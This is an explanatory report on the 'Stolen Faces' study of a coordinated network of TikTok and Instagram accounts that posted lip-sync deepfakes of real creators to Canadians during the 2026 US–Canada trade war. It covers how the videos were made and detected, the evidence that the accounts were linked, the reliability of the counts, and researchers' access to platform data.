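# The "Stolen Faces" report and the deepfake influencer network aimed at Canadians during the US–Canada trade war

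## The report, the people behind it and the political moment

On 12 November 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Montreal published *Stolen Faces* (Steel and seven colleagues, 2026), a report on a network of fake TikTok and Instagram accounts aimed at Canadians. The report counts at least 293 accounts, which posted 3,201 videos between 7 August and 4 November 2026 and drew 22.1 million plays. In many of the videos a real online creator appears to talk about the trade war between the United States and Canada, but the voice is not theirs and software has redrawn their mouth. The most-watched videos that the researchers checked contained clear falsehoods, and none of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI. Every account was still active on 11 November. Two days later, TikTok said it had removed deepfake videos (CTV News, *TikTok says it has taken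 down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods*, 2026).

These headline figures are counts of public posts, and they are minimums because the network was still publishing about 100 videos a day when the researchers stopped collecting. Steel and colleagues infer that the same people run all 293 accounts because the accounts share formats, titles, captions and even typos. They also infer that the operators work outside North America, and consider this almost certain. The researchers do not know what the network is for.

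### What the terms mean

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) describes deepfakes more broadly as realistic synthetic media, which would include invented faces as well as stolen ones. The narrower sense suits this case better because the people on screen are real and have audiences of their own.

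Most of this report concerns lip-sync deepfakes, which keep real footage and redraw only the mouth and lower face to match a new soundtrack. The soundtrack is usually a synthetic voice, meaning speech that an AI system produces from written text. In June 2026, for example, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. In October, an Instagram account called Raven posted what looked like the same woman in the same shot, now discussing Canadian job losses and American tariffs.

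Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who runs them. The phrase comes from Facebook, whose rules, as summarised by the Washington think tank FDD (2024), forbid users to hide the purpose of their activity or the identity of whoever is behind it. The term covers neither open coordination, such as a fan club posting in unison, nor one person acting alone under a false name. The posts themselves can be true. At least one operation of this kind had already focused on tariffs. *Tariff Tirade*, a report by the social media mapping company Graphika, describes more than 1,000 accounts on X that posed as ordinary users, stole content from real ones and attacked American trade policy. Some of those accounts concentrated on Canada, which they portrayed as standing up to bullying from Washington.

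A play is counted each time a video starts. Plays are a weak measure of audience size because one person can generate many of them and because videos on both platforms start automatically as the viewer scrolls. News coverage tended to report plays as views, which can easily be mistaken for viewers. The 22.1 million plays do not mean that half of Canada's population of just over 40 million saw the videos.

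### How a video finds people who never followed the account

TikTok opens on a "For You" feed, which a ranking system fills with videos from any account, including ones the user doesn't follow. Instagram does much the same with its short videos, or reels. Older social networks mostly showed users posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, so a new account started with almost no audience. The ranking system predicts which video a user is most likely to keep watching, based on what that person has watched to the end, replayed, liked, commented on, shared or skipped, on features of the video such as its caption and sound, and on settings such as language and country. Broadly, a video is shown to more people like its first viewers if they keep watching, and to few others if they swipe past it. The companies do not publish the exact weight given to each factor.

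People running a network of fake accounts therefore no longer need followers to reach an audience, though followers help. They also benefit from posting often, because each upload is another chance to catch on, and a script that fails in one version may do well in the next.

TikTok accounted for 82% of the network's plays, or roughly 18 million. Steel and colleagues report that most of its TikTok followers were in Canada (16,055) or the United States (14,467), so it presumably had fewer than about 61,000 followers there in total, or at least about 300 plays per follower. The accounts had posted an average of eleven videos each, so followers alone could hardly have produced that many plays. TikTok's recommendation feed is the most likely explanation, although play counts alone cannot rule out purchased plays.

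Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old political commentator, found deepfakes of himself circulating in October. He told Serapio (2026), in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation*, that people were researching Alberta's referendum online and that "these are the videos that are going up in their algorithm".

### The Observatory and its incident reports

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a joint project of McGill and the University of Toronto, did the research. It has tracked how information moves through Canadian media since 2019 and publishes through the Centre. The eight authors, who sign in alphabetical order, are Aengus Bridgman, Esli Chan, David Hobson, Sequoia Kim, Mathieu Lavigne, Manon Paquet, Chris Ross and Ben Steel. During the 2025 federal election, the Observatory published weekly assessments of bots, foreign interference, disinformation and deepfakes,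 and ran a public tipline. It also works through a wider group of researchers and civil society organisations, the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which the federal department Canadian Heritage funds.

Much of the Observatory's work is what it calls "unpermissioned research", in which its staff collect publicly visible material from a platform without asking the platform first. It reasons that companies have little incentive to let outsiders in, so research that waited for their consent would leave the most important questions unstudied. However, researchers working this way lack the companies' internal records, such as login histories and payment details, which could settle who runs an account.

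*Stolen Faces* was the Observatory's third exposure of a fake network in 2026. In April, the Observatory found 20 YouTube channels with nearly 40 million views, whose AI-generated videos treated Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States as normal prospects. The channels came down after press attention. In June, it described 340 Facebook pages that made money from AI-generated fake news. Steel and colleagues think the new network differs from both, partly because it stole living people's likenesses and partly because it had no visible way of making money.

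The Centre labels *Stolen Faces* an "incident report". The closest definition is in the Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *Information Incident Response Protocol* (2024), which describes an information incident as a disruption that significantly affects the flow or integrity of information and so harms, or could harm, the public, the government or Canadian democracy. The vocabulary comes from emergency management. An "incident commander" judges how fast a problem is spreading and how many people it affects, then assembles a team. The team issues a notification, updates and a final debrief, typically all within five weeks. *Monitoring & responding to information ecosystem incidents* (Phillips and Chan, 2025) explains the reasoning behind this approach. Chan also co-wrote *Stolen Faces* with seven others.

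The format is designed for speed, which is also its weakness. Under the protocol, a small panel of experts who did not work on an update reviews it within one working day, and the network warns that later results may revise earlier ones. The protocol has no category called "incident report", so it does not establish what review *Stolen Faces* went through. But the report was published eight days after data collection ended, which suggests haste. That is fast enough to be useful while the accounts are still live, and much faster than a journal would be.

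### The trade dispute

Videos about tariffs, trade talks, boycotts and the economic fallout accounted for 71% of the network's views. The trade dispute had worsened sharply in August, when the count of videos begins.

The USMCA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, took effect in July 2020. At its six-year review in July 2026, Canada and Mexico were willing to renew it, but the United States declined (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*). The agreement remains in force but will lapse in 2036 unless all three countries extend it. Separate talks on tariff relief collapsed in August, when Canada walked away over what *‘We are close,’ to deal with Canada, Trump’s trade representative says* (Global News, 2026) describes as last-minute terms.

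In the same month, the Trump administration put tariffs of 50% on a range of Canadian goods, including furniture, electronics, textiles and industrial machinery. It used Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which lets a president penalise countries that discriminate against American commerce, and cited Canadian restrictions affecting alcohol, dairy products and vehicles. Unlike some earlier tariffs, these have no general exemption for goods that qualify for preferential treatment under the USMCA. President Trump also threatened to raise the tariff on Canadian vehicles from 25% to 50% on 1 January. Canada retaliated in September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion (about US$20 billion) of American goods. On 29 September, the United States banned imports of certain Canadian products, including alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and some dairy.

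A popular boycott accompanied the governments' measures. Since early 2025, many Canadians had been avoiding American products and cancelling trips to the United States, and provincial liquor retailers had taken American alcohol off their shelves.

Mark Carney, Canada's Liberal prime minister since March 2025, previously ran the Bank of Canada and the Bank of England. Trump's tariffs and his talk of making Canada the 51st state won Carney support even in Alberta, where Liberal prime ministers are traditionally unpopular, according to ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026). Deepfake makers had used Carney's likeness well before this network appeared. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) describes fraudsters who altered footage of him to promote fake investment platforms, on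 websites that imitated Canadian news outlets such as the CBC.

By the time data collection ended, the two governments were talking again. Carney and Trump spoke on the weekend before the American midterms, and Carney then said that "more intense" negotiations had started (The Canadian Press, *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says*, 2026). *Canadian negotiators dispel idea Canada can just play for time* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that on 19 November Canada's negotiators argued behind closed doors that Canada should take a deal soon because waiting out Trump's last two years in office would be painful. As of 2 December there was no agreement, and Canadian officials were looking to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

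Real threats and deadlines continued throughout the network's three months, so viewers had little reason to find another one odd. The network's most-played story was about a "48-hour ultimatum" that Trump never issued.

### Four votes in a month

Quebec, Alberta, British Columbia and the United States voted between 5 October and 3 November. Steel and colleagues say that the network's activity coincided with these votes, and Serapio adds that its videos pushed content about them. This doesn't show that the operators meant to sway a result, because an operation that just followed whatever Canadians were arguing about would have produced the same pattern.

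Quebec voted first, on 5 October. The Parti Québécois, which wants the province to become a sovereign country, rose from three seats in 2022 to 59, with 28% of the vote, according to the election-night count in Planète 100.3's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026). That was short of the 64 seats needed for a majority, but the party's leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, became premier-elect. The Canadian Press noted in *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026) that the result opens the way to an eventual third referendum on sovereignty, after those of 1980 and 1995.

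Alberta's referendum on 19 October put ten questions to voters. The tenth, which drew the most attention, asked whether the province should stay in Canada or begin a process that could lead to a binding vote on separation. With 89% of votes counted, about 75% had chosen to stay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026). Results were closer on the other nine questions, which were largely about immigration and the constitution. Premier Danielle Smith, who opposed independence, had called the referendum under pressure from separatists in her party. The separatists took some comfort from winning about a quarter of the vote.

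British Columbia's election on 24 October had less to do with the country's survival. Premier David Eby of the centre-left NDP called it two years early and lost to the Conservatives, who won a majority (The Canadian Press, *B.C. election latest*, 2026). Their interim leader, Lorne Doerkson, was set to become premier (Patterson, *B.C. election*, 2026).

The American midterm elections followed on 3 November, the day before the researchers stopped collecting data. Democrats won both chambers of Congress amid concern over the cost of living. Canada's chief trade negotiator, Janice Charette, saw this as a chance to make the economic case against tariffs, but she cautioned that the Trump administration would still set trade policy. If Democrats passed a law to undo the tariffs and Trump vetoed it, they would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority required in each chamber to override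 the veto.

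## How the videos were made from real creators' footage

A typical video in the network began as a short clip of a real person talking to a camera. The operators wrote or generated a new script, used software to read it aloud, stretched the footage to the length of the speech, used other software to redraw the speaker's mouth to fit, and posted the result. No one outside the operation has seen this process, so Steel and colleagues inferred it from finished videos and the originals they could find. The evidence for the steps is good, but the software and the exact order are guesses.

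### Taking the clip

On 17 June, Ashley Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating. The Instagram account Raven used only the first 21 seconds of it to fill a 200-second reel, which it posted on 25 October. In the reel, Hetherington appears to talk about Alberta's referendum, held six days earlier, as well as jobs and tariffs.

She was one of many people whose likenesses the network used. Mon Carnet, a French-language technology podcast and newsletter from Montreal, put the number at 226 in its 13 November summary of *Stolen Faces*. If each of the 3,201 videos shows one face, that averages at most about 14 videos per person.

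Earlier makers of Canadian political spam got their presenters from other sources. Calgary Journal's *Fact file spam videos use actors to spread false Canadian political news* (2025) describes a TikTok video with more than a million views in which an AI avatar, an on-screen speaker animated by software, claimed that Alberta and Saskatchewan had officially made an "exit deal". Other channels used real people reading scripts that were at times full of errors and half-truths.

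Using a stolen clip avoids the cost of hiring a presenter, and the room, hair and hands look real because they are. Lip-sync software has to fake only the mouth. Chen and Xu (2026) point out in *LADDER* that this makes the resulting video cheap to produce and hard to spot.

### The script and the voice

Steel and colleagues say the network's scripts were often written by AI. A 200-second reel needs a script of roughly 500 words at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, and a language model can write that in seconds.

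The next step is to turn the script into speech. Written text does not specify how long each sound lasts, where the stress falls or when the speaker pauses, so a speech synthesiser fills these in from patterns in recordings of real people. Many older systems generated speech in two stages. The first predicted a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and the second turned the chart into a sound wave.

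Some newer systems work more like the language models behind chatbots. They represent sound as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, predicting each code from the text and the codes before it, and then convert the sequence into audio. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces three layers of codes. The first layer, at about 12 steps a second, sets rhythm and pacing. The second, at about 23, handles articulation, and the third, at about 47, adds fine detail.

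Each design leaves its own traces. Choosing from a fixed list of codes slightly rounds off the sound, and the rhythm layer can fall out of sync with the detail. Another system that Singh and colleagues tested builds the whole sound wave in a single network, which tends to leave faint, regular patterns at high frequencies. Software can detect these traces, but a casual listener does not hear them.

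Listeners are poor judges of synthetic voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings that included fakes from 138 speech systems. They caught 71.2% of the fakes but mistook more than a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. People have become more suspicious since 2021 but no better at telling the difference. In a comparable test that year, listeners caught 72.9% of the fakes and correctly recognised 72.7% of the genuine recordings.

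The way a voice pronounces local names can still reveal that it is synthetic. The voice in the "exit deal" video mispronounced Regina, the capital of Saskatchewan, a mistake a Canadian newsreader would be unlikely to make.

The operators could also have cloned each creator's voice. Cloning requires only seconds of recorded speech, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026). But the voice on Raven's reel does not match Hetherington's. Her followers might notice that at once, but a stranger who sees the reel in a feed has nothing to compare it with.

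### Redrawing the mouth

Lip-sync software works because each speech sound goes with a small range of mouth shapes. The lips close for "m", "b" and "p", for instance, and round for "oo". A neural network can learn these pairings from many hours of people talking on camera.

To make a fake, the software finds the face in each frame and blanks out its lower part. It then fills the gap with a mouth that matches the sound at that moment, using the rest of the face and other frames of the same person as a guide to skin, teeth and lighting. In the masking method described in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the head stays exactly where it was in the source frame. Many newer programs fill in the image by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a clear picture remains.

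The obvious flaws of early fakes, such as blurred teeth or lips that lag behind the words, are disappearing. The remaining traces are mostly in movement. *LoCC* (2026) presents a detector built around a model trained to reconstruct real mouths. The reconstruction closely matches genuine video, but with lip-sync deepfakes, small inconsistencies appear from one frame to the next.

Chen and Xu tracked 64 points around the lips in fakes from five lip-sync programs. Three of the programs moved the mouth more than a real speaker does, one moved it about as much, and one moved it less, at 71% of the real range. All five produced too much fine jitter for the size of the movement.

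She and colleagues studied head movement. People tend to move their heads slightly in time with their speech, but in a lip-sync deepfake the mouth follows the new words while the head still follows the old ones. In Raven's reel, Hetherington's head moves in time with remarks about dating while her lips form words about Alberta. A detector built on this mismatch scored over 97% on AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video.

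Such scores tend to fall when the fakes come from an unfamiliar program. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, trained a detector that averaged 95.8% accuracy across genuine videos and four kinds of fake. Its accuracy dropped to 82.8% on fakes from a program absent from its training. Chen and Xu set their detector to raise false alarms on 1% of genuine videos, but the rate rose to between 21% and 35% on a different collection. Adjusting the setting with 20 genuine videos from the new collection brought false alarms back to 3.5% or less. Heavier compression, which any clip copied between platforms is likely to have gone through, cut their detector's average AUC from 0.925 to 0.738.

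A detector's output alone would therefore be weak evidence that a particular reel is fake. Steel and colleagues had much stronger evidence for Raven's reel because they had found the original.

### What the pixel correlations show

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a number for its brightness. Correlation measures how closely two lists of such numbers rise and fall together. If x stands for the pixels of the original and y for those of the copy, with x̄ and ȳ as their averages, the standard formula is:

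r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose five neighbouring pixels in the original have brightness 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120. Their average is 80, so they differ from it by −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the squares of those differences add up to 4,000. Every copy in the table below has the same spread of values, so the bottom of the fraction is always 4,000 and only the top changes.

| Copy | Brightness of the five pixels | Top of the fraction | Correlation |
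|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel 30 brighter | 70, 90, 110, 130, 150 | 4,000 | 1.0 |
| First two values swapped | 60, 40, 80, 100, 120 | 3,600 | 0.9 |
| First and third values swapped | 80, 60, 40, 100, 120 | 2,400 | 0.6 |

As the second row shows, a correlation of 1 means two pictures have the same pattern of light and dark, even if one is brighter overall. This is useful because editing and re-uploading can lighten or darken a clip.

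Steel and colleagues compared Raven's reel with the original across the 21 copied seconds. The median correlation was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth. Squaring these figures shows that the original accounts for roughly 81% of the variation in the reel's hair, 71% in the eyes and 37% in the mouth.

The best explanation for a matching head with a mismatched mouth is that software redrew the mouth in the original footage. The hair matches so closely, frame after frame, that a lookalike or a second take is very unlikely, since nobody moves exactly the same way twice. The match also means that the operators did not generate the whole person from scratch. If they had only replaced the soundtrack, the mouth should have matched about as well as the eyes.

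None of the correlations reaches 1, presumably because resizing and compression slightly alter every part of the picture. Redrawing the mouth would not lower the correlation to zero, because the lips, teeth and chin are still in roughly the same places under the same light.

Heavy compression or a misalignment of a frame or two between the videos could explain part of the gap. Either would lower the mouth's figure the most, because the mouth moves faster than most of the face. The eyes are a reasonable check on this because they also move and blink, and their figure was still 0.84. A better check would be to run the same comparison on an unaltered re-upload of the original and see how far the mouth's figure falls.

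### Stretching 21 seconds to 200

Raven's reel plays the 21 seconds forward, then backward, then forward again, for about nine and a half passes in all. Each pass starts from the frame where the last one ended, so Hetherington's head doesn't jump at the joins, as it would if the clip restarted each time. For nearly half the reel, her blinks and gestures therefore run backward. Few viewers would notice this in someone sitting and talking, though a dropped object or a poured drink would give it away.

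Steel and colleagues line up the two videos starting 92 seconds into the reel. If the loop began with a forward pass, that is eight seconds into the fifth pass, when the footage is running forward again and can play in sync with the original.

The operators must have looped the footage before redrawing the mouth, or used software that did both together. The script runs for 200 seconds without repeating, so the mouth has to keep changing while the rest of the picture goes back and forth. Had they redrawn the mouth first, the lips would have matched the words for 21 seconds and then started to repeat.

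### One clip, six scripts

Between 23 and 30 October, another of the network's Instagram accounts posted six reels of Andrei Jikh, who makes videos about personal finance. Each reel had a different script, but all were built on the same clip. His head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in all six, and only his mouth movements differ.

In one way this is stronger evidence than the Hetherington comparison, because it doesn't depend on having the original. One clip can contain only one genuine set of mouth movements, so the mouth movements in at least five of the six reels must be fake. Innocent explanations are also weaker here, because the same account posted all six reels to the same platform within eight days. Differences in compression are therefore unlikely to explain why only the mouths differ.

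The case also shows that once the operators had a usable clip, they needed only a new script and software to make each further reel. They made no effort to keep the opinions they gave Jikh consistent. In one reel, the fake Jikh says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. Someone who saw both might have become suspicious, but most viewers had little chance to compare them because the feed picks videos one at a time. TikTok's automatic system labelled very few of the network's deepfakes as AI-generated.

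### How far to trust the shares of AI voices and scripts

Two close studies cannot show how the other 3,000 or so videos were made. According to Mon Carnet's summary, the voices were classed as synthetic in 94% of the videos across the network, and about 46% of the scripts were judged to be wholly machine-written. With this many videos, such figures almost certainly come from detection software, which sometimes flags genuine material as fake and sometimes misses fakes.

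Voice detectors vary widely in how often they flag genuine speech as fake and how often they miss fake speech. Selvarajan and colleagues report a test by an outside firm, Podonos, which used 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half generated by about 25 speech systems. Among the 18 commercial entries, false alarms ranged from 0.1% to 53.7% and misses from zero to 30.5%. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the company that came first, but Podonos did the scoring and didn't share the answers.

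A little algebra shows what such errors would do to the 94%. If f is the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, then:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − f − m)

Three of the 18 entries miss so many fakes that they would have flagged at most 86% of the videos even if every voice had been synthetic. For the other 15, including one that wrongly flags more than half of all genuine speech, a reading of 94% implies that between 94% and 97% of the voices were synthetic. False alarms have little effect on the estimate because so few of the voices were genuine.

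Clean studio clips averaging under five seconds are an easier test for detectors than TikTok videos with music and compression. Detectors also struggle with speech systems missing from their training data. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), performance collapsed on some of the eight such newer systems tested. Singh and colleagues, who work for a detection company, ran 12,000 synthetic clips from three recent systems through several detectors and found that a detector could do well against one system and fail against another.

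Other results are more encouraging. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector with an error rate of about 1.5% across 14 public test sets, at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common. *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2026) reports a test of two detectors on 40 one-minute excerpts of real conversation, which is messier than studio speech. The detectors raised false alarms 1.7% and 0.4% of the time.

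If the detector missed some fakes, the true share would be higher than 94%. The figure is seriously wrong only if the detector flags nearly everything. For the true share to be as low as 82%, a detector that caught 97% of fakes would have to raise false alarms on 80% of genuine voices. One free system in the Podonos test did label every clip as fake. The creators' original videos can be used to check the detector, which should pass Hetherington's own TikTok and flag Raven's version of it.

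Even if the 94% figure were exactly right, it would not be the share of lip-sync deepfakes, because a video can have a synthetic voice without a redrawn mouth.

The 46% figure for scripts is much less certain. Text detectors typically look at how predictable the wording is and how much the sentences vary, on the theory that people write less evenly than machines. The Quantum Record's *Rapid Increase in Fake Online Content Highlights Urgent Need for AI Detection* notes that these tools are improving but still produce too many false alarms and misses to be generally reliable.

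When a detector flags close to half the scripts as machine-written, both false flags and misses can distort the result. As a hypothetical example, a detector that wrongly flags 20% of human scripts and misses 10% of machine-written ones would flag 46% of all scripts if the true machine-written share were 37%. A more cautious detector, with rates of 1% and 40%, would also flag 46% if the true share were 76%.

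These scripts are also hard to assess with a text detector. An analyst must first transcribe them from the audio, which can introduce errors and loses the writer's punctuation. Many may be translations, if the operators work in another language. Some are also chatty. One of the Jikh reels opens with "Buckle up, guys", which could come from a language model told to sound like an influencer or from a real influencer's video that the operators copied.

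The 46% counts only scripts judged to be entirely machine-written, so the other 54% could include machine drafts that a person edited or human writing that a model reworded.

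## How researchers found the accounts and measured the network

Steel and colleagues searched Instagram and TikTok for other posts with the same format, titles, captions and typos as Raven's reel, and the matches led them to 293 accounts.

Researchers normally start a search like this with a few known examples. They search for an odd phrase from one caption, then read everything else posted by the accounts that used it. Those posts contain more odd phrases, which lead to more accounts. The search ends when new phrases stop leading to new accounts, or when the researchers run out of time.

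Account names are a less reliable sign that an account is fake. Raven's Instagram handle was jellyfish.3589427, and the account behind the six Jikh reels was anasxpongofurrov43. Both look machine-generated, but many real people have similar handles because they accepted the app's suggestion.

### Why a shared typo matters more than a shared topic

Two accounts that make the same spelling mistake in the same caption are much more likely to be connected than two that both posted about tariffs, as a great many Canadians did that autumn.

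A shared typo can be much stronger evidence of common control than a shared topic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every account in a network covers tariffs and half of them share a certain typo, while among unrelated accounts one in ten covers tariffs and one in 10,000 makes that typo by chance. A shared topic then multiplies the odds of common control by 10 (1 ÷ 0.1), and a shared typo multiplies them by 5,000 (0.5 ÷ 0.0001). If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, the topic would raise them to 1 to 100, and the typo would raise them to 5 to 1.

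Scholars of medieval manuscripts have long reasoned this way. If two copies of a text contain the same error, both probably descend from an earlier copy that had it, because scribes working separately would rarely make the same one. However, the shared error shows only where the text came from, not whether the scribes worked for the same master. Likewise, a typo that appears in two captions doesn't show that the same people run both accounts.

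A typo can spread in at least three other ways, the simplest of which is copying. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) mentions AI-generated personas, documented by the American broadcaster NPR, that repeated real creators' exact words, including stumbles and "ums". Someone who copies a whole caption will also copy its typos. But copycats usually wait to see what succeeds, so copying is a weak explanation when the same typo appears at about the same time on videos that hardly anyone has watched.

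Another possibility is that one supplier sells the same scripts or finished videos to several customers. ISPR describes at least 40 Chinese-language clips in which different AI narrators read identical scripts attacking Singapore's government. One team could have made and posted them all, or several customers could have bought the scripts from one writer. The third possibility is a software tool with a typo in its template, which would repeat the mistake for every user.

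Evidence about how people run the accounts can help to rule these out. In the Facebook network that the Observatory exposed in June, the operators created and renamed pages in synchronised batches, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026). A copycat can imitate a post after seeing it, but would struggle to rename pages at the same moment as a stranger. For the TikTok and Instagram network, data on when the operators registered accounts and posted videos provide some evidence of this kind, though Steel and colleagues use them mainly to work out where the operators are.

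The best explanation for accounts that match in format, titles, captions and typos is still that the same person or group controls them. The alternative that is hardest to rule out is a contractor making videos for more than one client. That would matter a great deal for judging motive, but it would hardly affect the audience figures, which count plays regardless of who ordered the videos.

### Accounts and plays on each platform

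TikTok had most of the accounts and most of the plays, but the average Instagram account did better.

| Platform | Accounts | Share of plays | Plays (approx.) | Plays per account (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 257 | 82% | 18.1 million | 70,500 |
| Instagram | 36 | 18% | 4.0 million | 110,500 |
| Both | 293 | 100% | 22.1 million | 75,400 |

The 57% gap is too large to come from rounding in the published percentages, but it does not show that Instagram's feed favored the network. With only 36 Instagram accounts, a single reel with about 1.4 million plays would be enough to produce the gap. The Instagram accounts may also have posted more videos each, and the two companies set their own rules for what counts as a play.

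### How fast it grew

During August's count, the number of active accounts rose from three to 157, and their combined output rose from two videos a day to 108. Because 157 accounts cannot all have posted on a day with 108 videos, "active" must refer to a period longer than a day, perhaps a week.

Active accounts posted an average of about two videos every three days both at the start (2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 a day) and at the end (108 ÷ 157 = 0.69), so the operators expanded almost entirely by adding accounts. The reason is unknown, but they may have wanted to limit the damage from losing any one account or to keep each account's pace low enough to look human. The steady rate is consistent with central management, but a software tool with a default schedule would produce it too.

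The network's output grew faster towards the end of the 90 days. It averaged about 36 videos a day, a third of its final pace, for a total of 3,201. A straight-line rise from two videos a day to 108 would have produced more, about 4,950. Growth by the same percentage every day, doubling output about every two weeks, would have produced fewer, about 2,400.

Besides the 157 accounts active at the end, another 136 had posted earlier but were no longer active, even though every account was still online a week later. At the usual rate, an account would need only about 16 days to post 11 videos, the average per account. The operators may have used accounts for a couple of weeks before switching to others, or paused some while others posted.

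### What the average hides

Dividing 22.1 million plays by 3,201 videos gives an average of about 6,900 plays per video, but a typical video may have had far fewer. For example, if nine videos had 500 plays each and a tenth had 64,500, the average would also be 6,900, but the median, or middle value, would be 500.

The network's actual play counts are lopsided too. Its most-played story, the invented "48-hour ultimatum", drew 5.1 million plays, or 23% of the total. The remaining videos averaged about 5,300 plays if that story appeared in a single video, or about 5,500 if it appeared in a hundred. Other hits presumably raise that average, so the typical video probably got far fewer plays.

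The network's reach therefore depended heavily on a small number of videos. Removing those videos early would have cut its reach far more than removing the same number at random.

### Why the counts could be wrong

The counts are minimums, since the network was still growing on 4 November. At about 100 videos a day, it would have added some 700 more by 11 November. Around 700 of the videos that Steel and colleagues counted, more than a fifth, would have been no more than a week old when collection ended, so they had little time to build up plays.

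The search finds accounts that resemble the known examples, so it could miss a batch with different captions and no shared typos. It also covered only two platforms, and the operators in the Canadian case may have used others. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told Canadian MPs in testimony published by openparliament.ca that it had identified more than 50 platforms and forums used by Spamouflage, a long-running operation originating in China.

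This problem was worse during the 2025 federal election, when Observatory staff found Facebook pages carrying fraudulent ads by scrolling through the site from a Canadian internet address. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025) warned that this was not a representative way to find pages, because Facebook's ranking system determined what the researchers saw. They could not tell how much of the network they had found. Tracing typos depends less on what a feed shows, although researchers still need to find the first examples.

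The list could also include accounts that don't belong to the network. An ordinary user who copied one of the network's captions could be added by mistake, and searching for phrases from that user's other posts could then bring in more unrelated accounts. Requiring several separate matches for each account reduces this risk. If 5% of the accounts were wrong, the true number would be about 278, which would change little. The play total is more sensitive to such errors because a single viral video from a wrongly included account could make up a large share of it.

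A platform's removals are an imperfect check on a list of accounts compiled by outside researchers, such as the 450 Facebook profiles and pages that FDD linked to Spamouflage in March 2024. If the platform leaves some of the accounts up, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the list is too broad, the platform is slow, or it requires stronger proof.

Plays can also be bought. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Latvia, tested sellers of fake engagement across seven platforms and received more than 100,000 units of fake engagement from over 30,000 fake accounts. On average the platforms removed just over half of the accounts identified, but Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. Faking most of the 22.1 million plays would be a far larger task, with no obvious benefit to a network that had no visible way of making money. It is more plausible that the network bought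 a few thousand plays to give new videos a start.

### What outsiders can see

Anyone can see a post's caption and play count. The platforms also know how many different people watched it and for how long, whether they found it through the feed or a search, and which accounts share a device or phone number. Meta told the MPs that in the Spamouflage case it had linked separate clusters of accounts to one operation, which it attributed to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

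CTV News reported on 13 November that TikTok said it had taken down accounts associated with the network. The removals make the count harder to repeat, because anyone trying would now need material the researchers had saved or TikTok's cooperation. The Observatory's partners had the same problem after hundreds of accounts on X posted about a rally in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in August 2024. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network's *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024) reported that 98% of the 300 accounts captured in screenshots had since disappeared.

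The researchers called for independent, high-quality data access for researchers and journalists, and said the way X, Meta and TikTok had eroded access was "enormously problematic". They noted that few Canadians think the policy response needs to include data access. Reset Tech, a group that studies digital threats, wants the government to go further and compel platforms to open their data to public-interest researchers, according to The Logic.

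Canada has no general law requiring platforms to give researchers data. Researchers can collect public posts themselves, as the Observatory does, or apply to the companies' research programmes, whose terms the companies can change. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks, including risks to elections.

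Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would give Canadian researchers narrower access to data. It would create a Digital Safety Commission that could order platforms to give accredited researchers access to data "referenced in a digital safety plan", as the law firm Fasken puts it in *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes these plans as public reports in which companies explain how they have met their duties under the law.

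How useful that would be in a case like this depends on what the plans have to cover. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists seven kinds of harmful content, including material that foments hatred or incites violence. It does not list false political claims or coordinated inauthentic behaviour. However, the bill would require platforms to label synthetic content, which it defines broadly enough to include lip-sync deepfakes. Researchers might therefore get data on how well the labels work, but have a weaker claim to the login records that could show who runs a network.

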